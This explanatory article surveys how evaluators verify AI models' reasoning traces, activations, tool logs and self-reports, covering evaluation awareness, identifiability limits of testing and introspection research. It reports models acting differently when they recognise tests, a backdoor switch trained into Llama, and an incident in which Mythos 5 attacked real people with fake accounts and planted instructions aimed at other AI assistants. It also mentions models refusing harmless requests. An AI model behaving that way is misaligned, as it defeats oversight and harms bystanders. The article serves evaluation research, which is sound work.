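# Verifying AI models' hidden outputs and self-reports

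## What is hidden in a model and what its self-reports claim

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce *hidden output*, which is anything a model produces that the public does not see. Many models write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and the company that runs them often shows only a summary of it. They also perform an enormous number of intermediate calculations to produce each answer. A model that works as an agent, carrying out a task on a computer over many steps, also leaves a log of the commands it ran. Models also make *self-reports*, which are statements about their own states, reasoning, behaviour or dispositions.

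Safety assessments now draw on both a model's internal calculations and its self-reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, covers analyses of those calculations and interviews with the model about its own welfare and preferences. *External evaluators*, people or bodies outside the developer that assess its models or practices, use the same kinds of material where they can get it, but they can check some kinds much more fully than others.

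### A model says it did not notice the test

Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and the evaluator wants to rule out that it did so because it recognised the test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and a model that has it may act differently with real users. The evaluator asks the model whether it recognised the test, and the model answers no.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has asked several models whether a finished session was an evaluation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) calls this method post-hoc questioning. The evaluator loads the session's transcript into the model's context, the text available to the model when it writes, and adds a final message asking the question. The model gives a short explanation and an answer.

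When a model is asked afterwards whether it was being tested, the question arrives in a new interaction. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that the reply therefore cannot show whether the model recognised the test while it was working on the original prompt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds a reason to doubt a yes: a question about tests is itself a sign of a test, so asking may create the awareness it was supposed to measure. Souly and colleagues showed models real coding sessions by AISI staff and simulated sessions on similar tasks, and the models answered "evaluation" at similar rates for both.

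Two measures of how often Claude models notice they are being tested moved in opposite directions between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, according to AISI figures cited by Donnelly and colleagues. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of the evaluation contexts and Opus 4.6 detected 45.5%. The rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. These spontaneous remarks alone would suggest that the newer model noticed tests less often. In a system card passage quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, Anthropic calls the apparent improvement confounded, because the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so.

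### The evidence around the answer

A model's reply is the easiest evidence to obtain, because anyone who can send the model a message can get one. The model generates it like any other text, one word or fragment at a time, from patterns it learned in training. Nothing in that process guarantees that whether the model writes "I did not notice" depends on whether it noticed.

A reasoning model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes on the way to an answer, before it replies. The unedited version is called *raw*. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who writes about these systems, objects to treating these traces as mysterious, because they are text like the rest of the response, written to a scratchpad. Developers can read them, as can anyone who runs an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the trained model for download, but users of commercial models mostly cannot. OpenAI's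 *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that, for safety, users get only a summary of the reasoning. The company's open-weight gpt-oss models do output the raw text, but according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the models on its own servers will not offer it for now.

External evaluators are somewhere in between, and their level of access depends on each agreement. In the case study, AISI had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. In a later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had it for every model they analysed, including OpenAI's. Evaluators without the full chain of thought work from a summary, which has to leave things out. If the model in our test run remarked in a single line of the raw text that the setup looked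 artificial, the summary might omit that line, and an evaluator reading only the summary could not tell.

A model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them. The resulting numbers are the model's *activations*. Its *weights* are the fixed numbers, produced by training, that determine how each layer calculates. Activations carry much of what the model has worked out about a text, but a human reader sees only raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) remark in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Even if nobody saved the activations, anyone who has the weights and the complete text of a session can recompute them by running the text through the model again.

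Doing so requires *white-box access*, the ability to read or change a model's weights or activations. Developers have it for their own models, and everyone has it for open-weight ones. Most outsiders have only *black-box access* to commercial models, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. There are also intermediate levels of access, which evaluators negotiate over. These limits affect which models researchers study. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models and no closed ones, because its method needed the probabilities that a model assigns to words, and most commercial services withhold them.

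An evaluator who doubts a model's denial that it recognised a test can examine its activations, but these may not show whether it recognised the test in a particular session. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to detect a property from activations, to six models. In each model, at least one layer separates test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That score measures how well the probe separates two sets of prompts, not how well it detects recognition in a single session. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a special character in its answer whenever it recognised a test, then tried to predict the character from the activations before it appeared. Ten probes and two other families of methods, all built without knowledge of what the character meant, failed to predict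 it reliably.

When a model acts as an agent, there are also *tool logs*, records of the commands it issued and the responses it got. The software around the model writes these logs, so they do not depend on how the model describes its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated an incident in July 2026 in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. The transcript records that the model submitted a malicious code change to someone's software project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas". The log shows what the model did, but not why, or whether the model's talk of personas had anything to do with it.

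Finally, a *developer assurance* is a statement of fact by the developer on which an evaluator's conclusion depends. Assessments contain more of these than a casual reader would notice. Anthropic states in the Opus 4.6 system card that its results refer to the final, publicly available version of the model unless it specifies otherwise, and that it ran the tests in-house except where it names an external tester. It also says that many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever training snapshot scored highest. These disclosures are sensible, but a reader outside the company has no independent way to confirm them.

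### Five questions about the same record

People who argue about this kind of evidence often confuse several questions that need separate answers. Suppose the developer gives our evaluator a chain of thought from the test run, and it contains no mention of a test.

A record is authentic if the named model produced the text in that run and nobody has altered it since. Evaluators can establish part of this themselves. For its case study, AISI reconstructed its staff's coding sessions from logged requests to Anthropic's service, so it had a first-hand record of what was sent and received. Evaluators cannot tell from such a log which model computed the replies. AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 and could at least compare it with the released model, which gave very similar results on other measures of whether it could spot a test when asked.

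An authentic transcript can still be incomplete, sometimes for innocent reasons. AISI runs its tests with a tool called Petri, in which a second model plays the user and simulates the surroundings. That model can roll the conversation back and try again, and it often does so when the model under test refuses or says it suspects a test. The test then has several branches, and a report on the final branch alone would omit the model's remark about being tested. Souly and colleagues therefore give separate figures for the last branch, for any branch and for the average over all branches.

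Reasoning text is also removed in ordinary operation. OpenAI says that with models such as o3 and o4-mini, the system discards the reasoning after each turn of a conversation and keeps only the inputs and outputs. It tells people who host gpt-oss to do much the same once the model has given a final answer. If an evaluator questions the model one turn later, the earlier reasoning is no longer in its context, so a "no" cannot draw on what that reasoning said.

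*Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. An evaluator could read every word of a model's reasoning and still be misled if it is unfaithful. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams worked with models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like a test. They resampled the reasoning until their detector found no remaining mention of being tested. One model still used type hints more in test-like settings, by 7.0%, and a smaller one by 65.3%. The first gap is small and the setup is artificial, but the results are enough to show that recognising a test can't be ruled out as an influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. A related property, *monitorability*, is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning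 text. Reasoning that misstates the cause of an answer may still help an observer anticipate what the model will do.

We can also ask whether a self-report is accurate and whether the state it describes caused it. A model that always denies noticing a test will be right about every test it missed, but its denials carry no information because it would give them either way. *Introspection*, in the sense most useful for verification, requires both accuracy and the causal link, though some researchers demand more. *Confabulation* is a plausible description that can pass for introspection but was not caused by the state it describes. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) notes that models' training data include examples of people introspecting, so a model can sound introspective without being so.

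Telling the two apart takes *ground truth*, an independently known fact to score the report against. Ground truth is sometimes available, as when Song and colleagues asked models which of two sentences was better English and compared the answers with the probabilities the same models assigned to the sentences, which anyone with the weights can compute. No such number exists for the question "did you recognise the test?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who train models to describe activations in words, acknowledge that they cannot validate their readings of evaluation awareness against ground truth because the underlying belief is unobservable. They rely instead on indirect evidence that the readings appear more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrite the tests to look more realistic. This is decent support for the method in aggregate, but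 it doesn't show whether any single reading is correct.

Even a model's correct answer may be a poor predictor of what it will do. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the progress summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before its attack, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four edits, the model said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers instead let it resume the task in a simulation, it continued the attack in every observed sample, even with all 16 edits. The question was about the situation and not strictly about the model itself, but an evaluator who used the answer to predict the model's behavior would have been wrong every time.

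Finally, a second party can usually *repeat the check* if the model is open, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released training code and trained decoders for several open models. Repeating their findings about Opus 4.6 requires access to its activations. For the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts while a larger group saw redacted ones. AISI is also sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, so that METR can conduct its own review. The general public cannot do a comparable check, so it has to judge the findings by who did the checking and what they were able to see.

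### Where the problem comes from

Psychologists found the same difficulty in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices using theories they already hold about what plausibly causes what, and that these explanations are correct when the theory happens to fit. They admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions had been no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

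Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, asked whether language models could have experiences, pain or desires, matters on which self-report is the main evidence in humans. They judged the self-reports of existing models spurious because imitation, training incentives and explicit instructions produced them. They proposed training models on questions about themselves to which the trainers already know the answers, in the hope that the skill would carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. Researchers would then test whether the reports stayed consistent across contexts and between similar models, how well they held up against contrary evidence, and whether a plausible internal state had helped cause them. Perez and Long were not confident that this would work, and they warned that the training might alter the states it was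 meant to reveal.

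## What testing can prove in principle

Most of the checks that Perez and Long proposed test a model's behaviour. A researcher asks the model questions and scores its answers, as in most safety evaluations. There are mathematical limits on what such tests can establish about a model's self-reports as well as its conduct, however carefully the evaluator designs them.

### Two models that pass the same tests

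In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks whether perfect test results can single out one account of how a model behaves in general. Statisticians call this a question of *identifiability*. An account is identifiable if no other account would have produced the same data.

An evaluation here means any finite procedure for interacting with a model, such as a benchmark or a simulated office job. It can produce only a limited set of transcripts, but the evaluator wants to know how likely the model is to give each response in every possible situation. The response can depend on the conversation so far and on a signal, which is anything the model can observe that correlates with being in a test. Examples of signals include an opening instruction that mentions an evaluation and formatting that real users rarely produce.

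Now take two models, A and B. Model A follows its developer's rules everywhere. Model B responds exactly as A does, with the same probabilities, in every situation the evaluation can reach and under every signal that occurs there, but it breaks the rules elsewhere. The probability of any test transcript, with z standing for the signal, is

P(transcript) = Σ over z of P(z | test) × ∏ P(message | past) × P(response | past, z)

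where the product runs over all the turns of the conversation. The evaluator's messages and the signals follow the same probabilities for both models, because the procedure is the same. The response terms match because B copies A throughout the evaluation. Every transcript is therefore equally probable from either model, and so is every score that anyone could compute from the transcripts. No method of telling A from B on this evidence can do better than guessing.

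The proof assumes that the evaluation covers only part of what could happen, that models are flexible enough to vary their behaviour with the signal, and that at least one pair like A and B exists. The last assumption matters most, since the conclusion follows from it in a few lines. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and accepts that it might not apply to a model too simple to represent its context.

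Testing is limited even when the model doesn't recognise tests, because any finite set of tests leaves some situations out. Software engineers have long known that a test suite provides no evidence about code it never runs, but they can usually narrow the gap by writing more tests. If the model responds to a signal that all the tests share, more tests of the same kind won't help, because they carry the signal too.

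Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents crossing a grid that contains deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. The first agent avoids the lava whether or not there are guardrails, while the second takes the safe path when it sees plenty of them and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In layouts where guardrails appeared only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.381%.

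Santos-Grueiro trained a hidden switch into Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, with about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when its opening instructions announced an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when they announced ordinary use. It chose correctly on every new prompt. An evaluator who used only the evaluation wording would have seen a model that always refuses. Santos-Grueiro uses this result to answer the objection that training favours simple behaviour, and that a rule with a hidden switch is more complicated than a rule without one.

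This shows that the pair can exist, but it is weaker evidence of how often it will. The training rewarded the switch directly, and the switch was brittle. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model produced a valid label in only a third of 2,880 cases, and all but one of those labels were "refuse", whichever setting the instructions described. Whether training for other purposes produces a more robust switch would have to be tested separately.

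Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the information that the model's inputs carry about whether it is being tested, assuming that tests and real use are equally common. The probability of any behaviour can then differ between the two by at most √(2I). If tests look exactly like real use, I is zero and the behaviour has to match, which is a good argument for realistic tests. But the bound loosens quickly as I grows. A leak of only 0.005 units allows a difference of 10 percentage points, while a cue that fully reveals the test carries 0.69 units (the natural logarithm of 2).

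The other remedy is to add the model's internal states to the record. Two models that write identical answers may compute them differently. For example, model B may have to detect whether it is being tested. If this changes its activations on even some of the test transcripts, an evaluator with white-box access can in principle distinguish it from model A.

Santos-Grueiro does not claim that white-box access solves the problem, or that current tools support firm guarantees. How to establish that an internal feature reflects robustly good behaviour, rather than a shortcut that happens to work in tests, remains an open problem. The evaluator also normally has only one model to examine, with no certified copy of A for comparison. Even clear evidence that the model recognises tests would not be conclusive, since a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

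### What a clean run of tests shows

Leave test recognition aside for a moment, and suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials, each with the same probability p of a failure. The probability of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So 300 clean trials give a 95% upper bound of about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean run of that length would happen at most about 5% of the time.

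Even 300 trials without a failure can't rule out rare failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 sessions would pass all 300 trials 74% of the time, and it would fail about 1,000 times in a million real sessions. To bound the failure rate at one in 10,000, the evaluator needs 30,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the situations the evaluator cares about. Test recognition undermines both assumptions. If all 300 trials open with the same telltale instruction, every result depends on whether the model recognises it. A model that does, and behaves well in response, will produce 300 clean results, but those after the first add no evidence. The shortcut-taking agent on the lava grid failed about 8 times in 100,000 test runs, so the usual statistics would put its failure rate below 0.02%. When guardrails were missing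 from half the layouts, the rate was 48%.

Recognition that varies from trial to trial weakens the bound less. Suppose a model recognises some share of the tests, independently in each trial, and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. At 45.5% recognition, the share of tests that Opus 4.6 detected when asked, about 164 of 300 trials would count, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1% to 1.8%. At 90% recognition, 30 trials would count and the bound would be about 10%. If the model recognised every test, there would be no bound. The evaluator doesn't know the share, which is one reason to want a trustworthy answer when asking the model whether it noticed a test.

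### How much a self-report is worth

A model's answer can be useful evidence even if the model is often wrong. The strength of that evidence is measured by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the model gives the answer when it is true divided by how often it gives the answer when it is false. Multiplying the prior odds that the answer is true by this ratio gives the odds after the model has answered.

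The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model recognised a given test. When it did, it says so 20% of the time (the hit rate), and when it didn't, it wrongly claims to have done so 1% of the time (the false-alarm rate). In 1,000 such sessions:

| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the test | 20 | 80 | 100 |
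| Did not recognise it | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

Of the 29 sessions with a "yes", 20 involved real recognition, so a "yes" raises the probability of recognition from 10% to about 69%. Its likelihood ratio is 20. A "no" provides almost no evidence against recognition. Its likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, and it lowers the probability only to about 8%, because this model fails to report recognition four times out of five.

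The value of a "yes" depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 10% instead of 1%, there would be 90 false claims alongside the 20 true ones, and a "yes" would raise the probability only to 18%. A model that denies everything has a ratio of 1, and the answers Souly and colleagues got about real and simulated coding sessions came close to that. The evaluator can't strengthen a weak answer by asking ten times and multiplying the ratios, because whatever produced the first wrong answer will probably produce the others.

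Applying this arithmetic to a real model requires measuring the rates. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) could do so because he planted known concepts in the activations of Claude models. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable conditions. He cautions that it is unclear how results from such an unnatural setting apply to ordinary ones. For test recognition, neither rate can be measured directly because there is no ground truth. A model might also answer truthfully when it recognises a calibration exercise and differently elsewhere, which would leave the evaluator with the same problem as models A and B.

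### Rival standards for introspection

Researchers disagree about how a self-report must be produced to count as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) require only that the report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. In their example, a model wrote a text and then used the text's style to estimate its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. The setting influenced the estimate through the text, but another reader could have made the same estimate from the same text.

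Binder and colleagues (2024) define introspection as a model's ability to access facts about itself that it could not have derived from its training data. So they tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model that has the same information about the first, and found some advantage. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point to a limitation that Binder and colleagues acknowledge. A model asked what it would do in some situation might work through the situation and report the result without examining any internal state.

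Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald (2025) require a self-report to show *privileged access*, meaning that it is more reliable than any outside method that uses the same amount of computation or less. A model's estimate of its own sampling temperature from the style of its output does not qualify if an outsider can estimate it equally well. This standard is practical for evaluators, who have little reason to rely on a self-report when an outside check that takes little computation would be just as reliable.

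Lindsey requires a model's self-report to be accurate and grounded, meaning that the report would have been different if the internal state it describes had been different. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training is accurate but not grounded. The state must also influence the report through a path that stays inside the model. A model that concludes something has tampered with it after reading its own strange earlier replies doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone could see the same evidence.

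Lindsey's last requirement is a *metacognitive representation*, an internal record that the model is in a certain state. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with the word it was already inclined to produce, without first recognizing its state. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. To answer "yes", the model seems to need some internal representation that something is unusual, and the inclination to say "love" is not enough. He regards this as only indirect evidence of such representations.

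Singh and colleagues argue for a stricter standard. They accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not that it is sufficient, because everything a language model does involves computing over internal states. A model that labels a film review as positive reads the label off its activations, and nobody takes this to be introspection about its representation of the review. A question whose answer happens to depend on the activations may need no other mechanism. It looks special to an outsider who can't read them, but answering it may be an ordinary task for the model.

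Singh and colleagues require introspection to be a *second-order* process, one that takes another of the system's own computations as its input. They draw on research on people to work out how to recognise such a process. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one is much better at judging when they are right, and disrupting certain areas at the front of the brain can impair people's confidence judgements without affecting their performance on the task. Comparable evidence in a model might be an intervention that disrupts its reports about a computation without disrupting the computation. Singh and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone could never establish introspection in this sense, even if a model passed every behavioural test they could devise.

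These standards serve different purposes. If an evaluator wants to know whether the model recognised a test, a reliable first-order readout would be as useful as a second-order one. Grounding matters more to that evaluator, because a report that is accurate for unrelated reasons may become inaccurate when circumstances change. The stricter standard matters for claims about what kind of mind a model has, and perhaps for predicting how far an ability shown on one kind of state extends to others.

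### Objections to calling it introspection

Some philosophers think that even a well-grounded report would not be introspection. They dispute Kammerer and Frankish's (2023) functional account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that it can use to control its behaviour. The definition is deliberately neutral about consciousness and is meant to cover animals and machines whose self-monitoring may work quite differently from ours.

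Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that introspection needs a subject who persists through it. A chatbot writes "I" throughout a conversation, but its replies come from separate processing events, possibly in different data centres, connected mainly by a text record that the system rereads at each step. Zakharova compares the result to a fictional character's diary, which can be full of introspection even though the character doesn't exist. She acknowledges that a critic might accept a subject that lasts only for a single pass of computation. Even so, the objection has a practical counterpart in post-hoc questioning, where the evaluator asks one run of a model about what happened in another.

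She also argues that a person can be wrong about being hungry, but cannot sensibly think "someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. A model that estimates its temperature from a passage of text lacks this immunity, because it would give the same estimate if another system had written the passage. This criticism of the temperature experiment is convincing, but it is weaker against Lindsey's experiments, in which the planted concept appears nowhere in the text the model receives.

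Zakharova's remaining objection is that the functional account counts far too much as introspection. A smart heating system monitors the temperature in each room, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone, and nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a heating system's states aren't mental, but Zakharova replies that their account doesn't require a system to represent its states as mental, so exactly the same mechanism could monitor mental or non-mental states. Their account excludes some self-knowledge, such as what a scientist learns about her own mind by applying a theory to her brain scans, but Zakharova finds no explicit line in it between introspection and ordinary self-regulation.

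A defender of the functional account can give up the disputed word and still keep most of what an evaluator needs. The heating system's reports are useful because someone can check its sensors against a thermometer, whether or not there is a subject behind the reports. Lindsey similarly claims only a functional and highly unreliable form of introspective awareness, and leaves open whether models have subjective experience. The objections matter more for Perez and Long's original purpose. Researchers who want to use a model's reports as evidence that it has experiences can't set aside the question of whether there is a subject to have them.

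## Experiments that question a model from outside

A researcher can ask a model what it would do and then run it to check the answer. Self-reports about behaviour are therefore the easiest kind to score, and the method needs no access to weights or activations. To test for privileged access, the researcher also needs an outsider to attempt the same prediction.

### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

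Binder, Chua and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Looking Inward* (2025), first circulated in 2024. They put an ordinary prompt inside a hypothetical question. For example, they asked the model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate session they gave the model the bare prompt. If it wrote "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". They asked for a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer the prompt. They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without a chain of thought.

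Without extra training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore *fine-tuned* them (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of task that this training had left out.

The main comparison is between M1, a model trained on examples of its own behaviour, and M2, a different model trained on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour. If M1 relied only on these examples to predict itself, M2 should predict M1 equally well. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6%. A difference in general ability can't explain an advantage that appears in both directions. More examples didn't close the gap, since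 GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of M1, the self-trained GPT-4o, to see whether its predictions would change too. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the training data included no hypothetical questions. The fine-tuning also changed M1's responses to prompts outside that data. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If M1 had relied on a memorised description of its former behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

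The method worked only for short answers. The models could not reliably predict the third word of their output or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also failed to predict whether their answers would be biased towards an opinion. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works through the embedded prompt before it answers, in which case the task would get harder as the response gets longer. This seriously limits the method's use in safety work, because an agent's session can be far longer than a short story.

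### Why a second experiment found nothing

Song and colleagues found no self-advantage in their 21 open models. They took pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differed in a way that made one of them ungrammatical, and measured each model's direct preference as

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. Then they correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures move together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

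Some of the models differed only in the random seed used for training. If a model has privileged access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a model that differs only in seed. Song and colleagues found no such effect after adjusting for how similar the models were to each other. The correlations between answers and probabilities were low, never above 0.25 even within a single model, although the models were good at picking the grammatical sentence whether judged by their answers or their probabilities. A second experiment gave the same result. It asked which of two words better continued a text, and some of the texts were random strings of words with no right answer.

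The two findings are compatible. Binder's models showed an advantage after training on thousands of examples, while Song's had no such training. Without it, Binder's models were also poor at predicting themselves.

The experiments also used different outside models. GPT-4o and Llama come from different developers and learned from different data, so each has tendencies that may be hard for the other to imitate, while a near twin has almost the same tendencies. Lindsey thinks that a model predicts itself better because it has access to its own learned abstractions, and that this doesn't require explicit awareness of its own processing. If he is right, M1's advantage should shrink when M2 is a near twin with the same training. Neither experiment tested that combination.

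The outsider can be a simple classifier rather than a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study by Ji-An and colleagues in which models learned to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the input words, in the form they take before the model's layers process them, and it predicted the labels as well as the model or better. When they constructed labels that no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. The model had apparently been working out the original labels from the text rather than by observing its activations.

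### Explaining an answer

Evaluators often ask a model why it gave an answer, and they can test the explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, none of which they had trained for the task. A model might judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain its judgement. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a patient who differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

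(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score would be 9/30, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. In all five families, the models' own explanations were better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence of some privileged access, though part of the advantage may come from reasoning text that the model could use and the other model could not. But most of an explanation's value came from a sensible account of the case that another capable model could also have written.

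Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The trained models did substantially better than untrained ones, even on prompts from a source not used in training. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models did this through privileged access. A survey chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for such access mixed, which seems fair. The advantages that do appear concern single answers to particular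 prompts, and they are small without special training.

### Dispositions learned in fine-tuning

Researchers can also train a model to have a new habit and test whether it can describe that habit. This provides unusually good ground truth, because they know what they trained. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, without any description of it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), which recreates their settings in open models, lists three behaviours: taking risky economic decisions, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model manipulates someone into saying a secret word. Models trained on insecure code could then produce statements such as "The code I write is insecure."

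Song and colleagues suggest a less interesting explanation. The models' original training text may already have linked insecure code with talk of producing dangerous code, so the new training could have strengthened both together. A study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues discuss, weakens this explanation. It trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. No earlier text could have linked these weights to a self-description, yet the models reported them accurately. The models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing each decision as they made it, but an evaluator who wants to know about a disposition could use either kind of report.

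Such reports can also change when the disposition does. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studies models that became broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. These models described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions moved back towards normal after further training corrected the behaviour. The pattern was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia and weaker in those fine-tuned on code, some of which answered the questions with irrelevant code instructions. The paper recommends self-reports as a supplement to behavioural tests during fine-tuning. This use is reasonable because a developer can compare the same model's answers before and after training instead of taking any single answer at face value.

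### Questionnaires and forecasts

Most evaluators test a finished model whose dispositions nobody deliberately installed. A questionnaire is an easy way to ask about those dispositions, and models answer questionnaires very consistently. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes a set of 300 items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave each item to 25 models 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The models' scores on the traits derived from these items hardly varied between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965.

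The models' self-descriptions barely matched their behaviour. Contreras collected their replies to everyday requests and had 151 people rate a sample for the same traits. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09. Human raters and a panel of AI judges agreed at 0.51, so observers could see the traits. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait that people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

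The format of the questions mattered too. Contreras wrote multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits and found that they ranked the models in an unrelated order, with an average correlation of −0.07. He also found that self-reports can look more accurate when evaluators check them against AI judges' ratings instead of people's. On a trait he calls responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's.

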